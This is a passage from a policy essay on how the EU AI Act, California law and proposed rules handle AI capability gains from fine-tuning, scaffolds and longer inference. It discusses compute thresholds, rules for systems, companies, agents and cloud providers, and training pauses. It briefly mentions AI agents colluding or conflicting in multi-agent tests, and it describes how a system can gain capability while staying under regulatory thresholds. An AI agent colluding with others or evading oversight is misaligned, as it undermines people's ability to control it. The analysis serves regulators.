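$$C_{\text{change}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the company should use a limit of a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

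The limit applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when the original provider develops its model further, even after release, the result is legally still the same model. The provider's existing duties therefore continue. A company that only builds a product around the model takes on the duties for AI systems, while the original provider keeps those for the model.

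Few fine-tuning projects use close to a third of the original model's training compute. Even the most compute-intensive one in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues used only about 10%. The European Commission intends few projects to reach the one-third threshold, because it wants most companies to be able to adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

A relative limit also gets looser as models grow. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which never became law, would have set a fixed limit, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For an original model trained with $10^{27}$ operations, the EU limit would be about $3.3 \times 10^{26}$, or 11 times as high. The EU guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still read the Act differently.

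### A gain that crosses no threshold

An invented example shows how these limits leave room for a large gain. A common estimate of training compute, which Ruiloba Portilla also uses, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its developer releases the weights, and a small company makes three changes:

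1. It tunes the model to use security tools, with 0.1% of the original compute, or $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The limit for becoming a provider is $3 \times 10^{24}$, more than 300 times higher.
2. It builds a scaffold, which takes no training compute.
3. It allows 14 times as many tokens per task. On the science test in Ruiloba Portilla's data, that made up for having a tenth of the training compute.

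On that test, the system might now match a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the scaffold and tuning could help further on security work. If a developer had trained a model with that much compute, the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk. But this system's recorded total has risen only from 9.000 to $9.009 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

In this case, the Commission could still designate the original model, and ordinary law on hacking and liability would still apply to the company. But somebody would first have to find out what the system can do. The tenfold substitution comes from one test and stops working once extra tokens no longer help, so it would be wrong to treat every model just below a threshold as ten times larger than it is.

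### Why keep training compute as the trigger

A developer can calculate training compute, $6ND$, before it starts training. It can't know a benchmark score that early, and the score will also depend on the scaffold and token budget. California's law tells a state department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders find it harder to verify, since most leading companies don't publish the figure, but a regulator could ask for records of chip use.

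The European Commission makes a similar argument for its lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present, because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

A high threshold also exempts almost all companies from the rules. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the companies that SB 53 covers as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A start-up that builds a scaffold for accountants can tell without hiring a lawyer that it has not built a frontier model.

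Training compute is still some indication of how dangerous a model is. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A regulator that can inspect only a few models should probably start with those trained with the most compute.

### Why inference scaling weakens the trigger

Ord has warned that inference scaling could undermine training-compute thresholds in two ways: users can run a model for longer, and developers can use long runs to produce training data for the next model. The evidence on the first is fairly reassuring so far, because longer runs made up for only about a tenfold difference in training compute. But thresholds differ by factors of ten, so a tenfold error is enough to put a model on the wrong side of one.

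Longer runs are also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than the standard recipe suggests. Relative to that recipe, model size has roughly halved every 15 months. A smaller model costs less per token, so a user can buy more tokens for the same money.

Ord's second route is harder to deal with in law. Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to produce good solutions with an existing model, and another $6 \times 10^{25}$ to train a new model on them. The total exceeds $10^{26}$ only if both count. California's definition covers the training run and later modifications but doesn't mention computing power used to produce the data. A regulator could close this gap with a clearer definition, but no similar fix would work for the tokens that users consume after release.

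Ruiloba Portilla suggests that regulators allow for inference gains when they set thresholds. The simplest way would be to lower the threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$, but this would cover more developers, many of whose models nobody will ever run with enough inference compute to make up the difference. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models at the $10^{23}$ level, which gives an idea of how quickly the number of models covered grows as the threshold falls.

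Training compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers to examine first than for ruling out models as safe to ignore. The EU's power to designate smaller models reflects this. California's legislators also accept that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, but left that problem to later legislation.

### Rules for systems

Goemans and colleagues would make the builder of a system responsible for some of its risks when the system is much more capable than the model inside it. The builder of an advanced coding or cybersecurity agent, for example, would test the whole agent for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. This is the most direct way to regulate systems gain, and it would also cover longer reasoning if the builder tests the agent with the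 budget customers will use.

Rules for systems are hard to target because thousands of companies build on the same few models, and most of their products add nothing dangerous. A rule for systems with "significant uplift" would need a baseline, and there isn't an agreed one. For example, GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from OpenAI's memory features counts as uplift only if the regulator treats the standard scaffold as the baseline.

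The EU already regulates systems, but it classifies them by the risks of their use, so an agent that is unusually good at finding security flaws doesn't necessarily count as high-risk. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also gives an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system per year. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the change mainly bought time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

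A large company can pay for safety tests on each product, but a team of three may not be able to. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) suggest that governments consider subsidising these tests for smaller builders. Subsidies would make rules on systems fairer, but they wouldn't help with builders who hide what they are doing.

### Rules for companies

Entity governance applies to the organisation rather than to a model or system. It can require a company to have a safety team, a way for staff to report concerns, and a person accountable for risky decisions. Stricter versions would require companies to register or get permission before they operate.

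Rules for companies can cover inference and systems gains inside the company. A firm might have to review a model again before offering it with much longer reasoning, or test a new scaffold for misuse before releasing it. The rules can also cover a powerful scaffold that a developer builds for its own staff and never sells. California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and normally to send the state a summary every three months. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

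But these state rules still depend on training compute. A company with $10 billion in revenue and the best scaffold available isn't a frontier developer under them if it runs somebody else's model. A law could add another criterion, such as how much a company spends on running models, but it would have to distinguish risky work from ordinary heavy use by banks or search engines.

Goemans and colleagues see three other problems with regulating companies. Such rules do little about open-weight models run by scattered users. Licences can protect large firms from new competitors. And a company can treat its duties as paperwork, for example by holding quarterly committee meetings that never lead it to stop anything.

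### Rules for delegation to agents

Agent governance limits what people may delegate to AI agents and how the agents interact. For example, a company might let an agent book travel but forbid it to spend more than $500 or sign contracts. It might also give the agent an identifier, so that a hotel can trace a strange request to the company responsible. Goemans and colleagues also count common protocols for communication between agents, and tests that put several agents together, as agent governance.

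They think these measures could reduce the risks from systems gain and from the wide spread of AI. Limits on access are useful even when nobody knows how capable an agent is, because an agent without access to the payment system can't take money from it, whatever scaffold it uses. Testing several agents together can reveal coordination failures, conflict and collusion, which don't show up in tests of a single model.

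The main technical problem is adoption. An identifier helps only if websites check it and other agents can't forge it, and a criminal who runs a private scaffold will leave it out. Delegation rules therefore seem better suited to preventing accidents by legitimate users than to stopping determined attackers. Identifiers also threaten privacy, because a record that traces every agent to its owner can reveal where the owner shops, travels or seeks medical advice.

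### Rules for cloud providers

Long runs need computing power, and many people rent it from a few cloud companies. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which those companies could watch for dangerous uses of inference gain:

- They could verify who their customers are, as banks do.
- They could scan a selected part of customers' activity for signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen.
- They could look for unusual patterns in how much computing power a customer uses, without reading the content.

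Identity checks, content scanning and monitoring of computing use all have serious weaknesses. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with some privacy rules. Scanning content may breach contracts, and for customers who rent bare hardware or have very confidential work, it may require encryption techniques that aren't mature enough. Monitoring only the amount of computing power avoids reading anyone's text, but dangerous runs may not stand out. AISI's most expensive attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, which would go unnoticed in an ordinary software company's monthly bill.

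Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising when combined, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A content scanner catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If the company inspects only flagged customers who also show a suspicious spike in computing use, and that signal is independent of the scanner and equally accurate, it inspects 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers.

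The numbers are invented, and real signals would overlap. A legitimate security firm writes about attacks and also runs models for hours, so it would set off both alarms. A verified identity helps here because the cloud company would know that the customer does such work for a living.

Cloud rules also don't cover anyone who owns enough hardware to run models themselves. The small Qwen model that matched o3-mini through extra inference needs only an ordinary graphics card. Larger open-weight models need more expensive machines, but a state or a wealthy criminal group can buy those. Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is legally, technically and commercially feasible.

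### Making society harder to harm

Some gains will get past all of these rules, so Goemans and colleagues recommend preparing for harmful uses as well as trying to prevent them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one example. A person with a capable model and secret data on pathogens still needs physical material, and a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence. The US government's AI Action Plan requires researchers with federal funding to use suppliers that screen orders properly.

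Resilience can help against every kind of non-model gain because it doesn't depend on where the capability came from. Faster security updates, for example, would give attackers less time to turn a published fix into a working exploit, whether they used a better model or a better scaffold. But each measure deals with a particular danger (DNA screening doesn't protect a power grid), and somebody has to pay for it before the danger is obvious.

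This kind of protection may matter most for asset gain, which the other rules barely cover. Governments hold many of the restricted assets, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Developers can test a model with a security agency's secret data only if the agency cooperates.

### Is it too early for these rules?

Critics could object that many of these rules are premature. Rules for companies may produce compliance only on paper, rules for systems would have to cover a huge number of different builders, and cloud rules face all the obstacles above. Governments that try everything at once may spread their few experts too thinly and create overlapping duties.

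Goemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept much of it. They don't claim that governments could introduce all the rules now, and they concede that some of the obstacles may be insurmountable. But they reply that preparation takes time, so governments that wait until model-level rules have clearly failed will have nothing ready to replace or support them.

That is a good reason to study the alternatives but a weaker one to legislate. It also depends on non-model gains continuing to grow in importance, which the recent improvement in pre-training makes less certain. Some steps seem worthwhile either way. For example, recording the scaffold and token budget in incident reports would take little effort and would let regulators see whether dangerous capability is coming from outside the model.

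### What a pause in training would leave out

The same gap affects proposals to pause AI development. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above $10^{22}$ FLOP. It would also ban post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, so that developers couldn't move a large training run to a later stage.

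These limits would stop frontier training as companies do it today, but they would not restrict most non-model gains. Tuning a $10^{24}$ FLOP model to use tools, at 0.1% of its training compute, would take $10^{21}$ FLOP, one hundredth of the post-training limit. Prompts and scaffolds are text and code, which inspectors cannot count from outside a data centre. People could also keep improving systems built on any existing models that remained in use.

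A ban on training might increase inference gains for a while, because companies could use the idle chips to run their models for longer. A ban on new data centres would limit the computing power available for both training and inference, but people could still build better scaffolds with the models and chips they already had.

The first reply from supporters of a pause is that gains outside the model may run out. Extra tokens eventually stopped helping models from every release period in Ruiloba Portilla's data, and developers may find the easiest improvements to scaffolds first. If a fixed model can become only two or three times more useful, a pause would still prevent most of the change that people fear. But nobody has measured such a ceiling for scaffolds, so this reply is partly a guess.

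Another reply is that some gains need better models. Teams of agents may work badly until each agent is reliable enough to do its share, and Goemans and colleagues themselves argue that stronger models make more complex systems possible. Results on AISI's Zero Energy network support this: GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but both GPT-6 models succeeded. A pause before GPT-6 would have prevented that jump unless somebody had found a far better way to use the older model.

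A pause would also give testers more time. At present they have a few weeks with each model before the next one arrives. With a fixed set of models, they could try larger budgets and better scaffolds, and defenders could repair the weaknesses the testers found. People looking for dangerous uses would have the same extra time, but they wouldn't get a stronger model every few months.

These replies make a reasonable case that a training pause could reduce risk without stopping every gain, but they don't show that it would stop capability from rising. To know whether its pause was working, a government would have to keep testing the old models in new scaffolds and with larger budgets for as long as the pause lasted.
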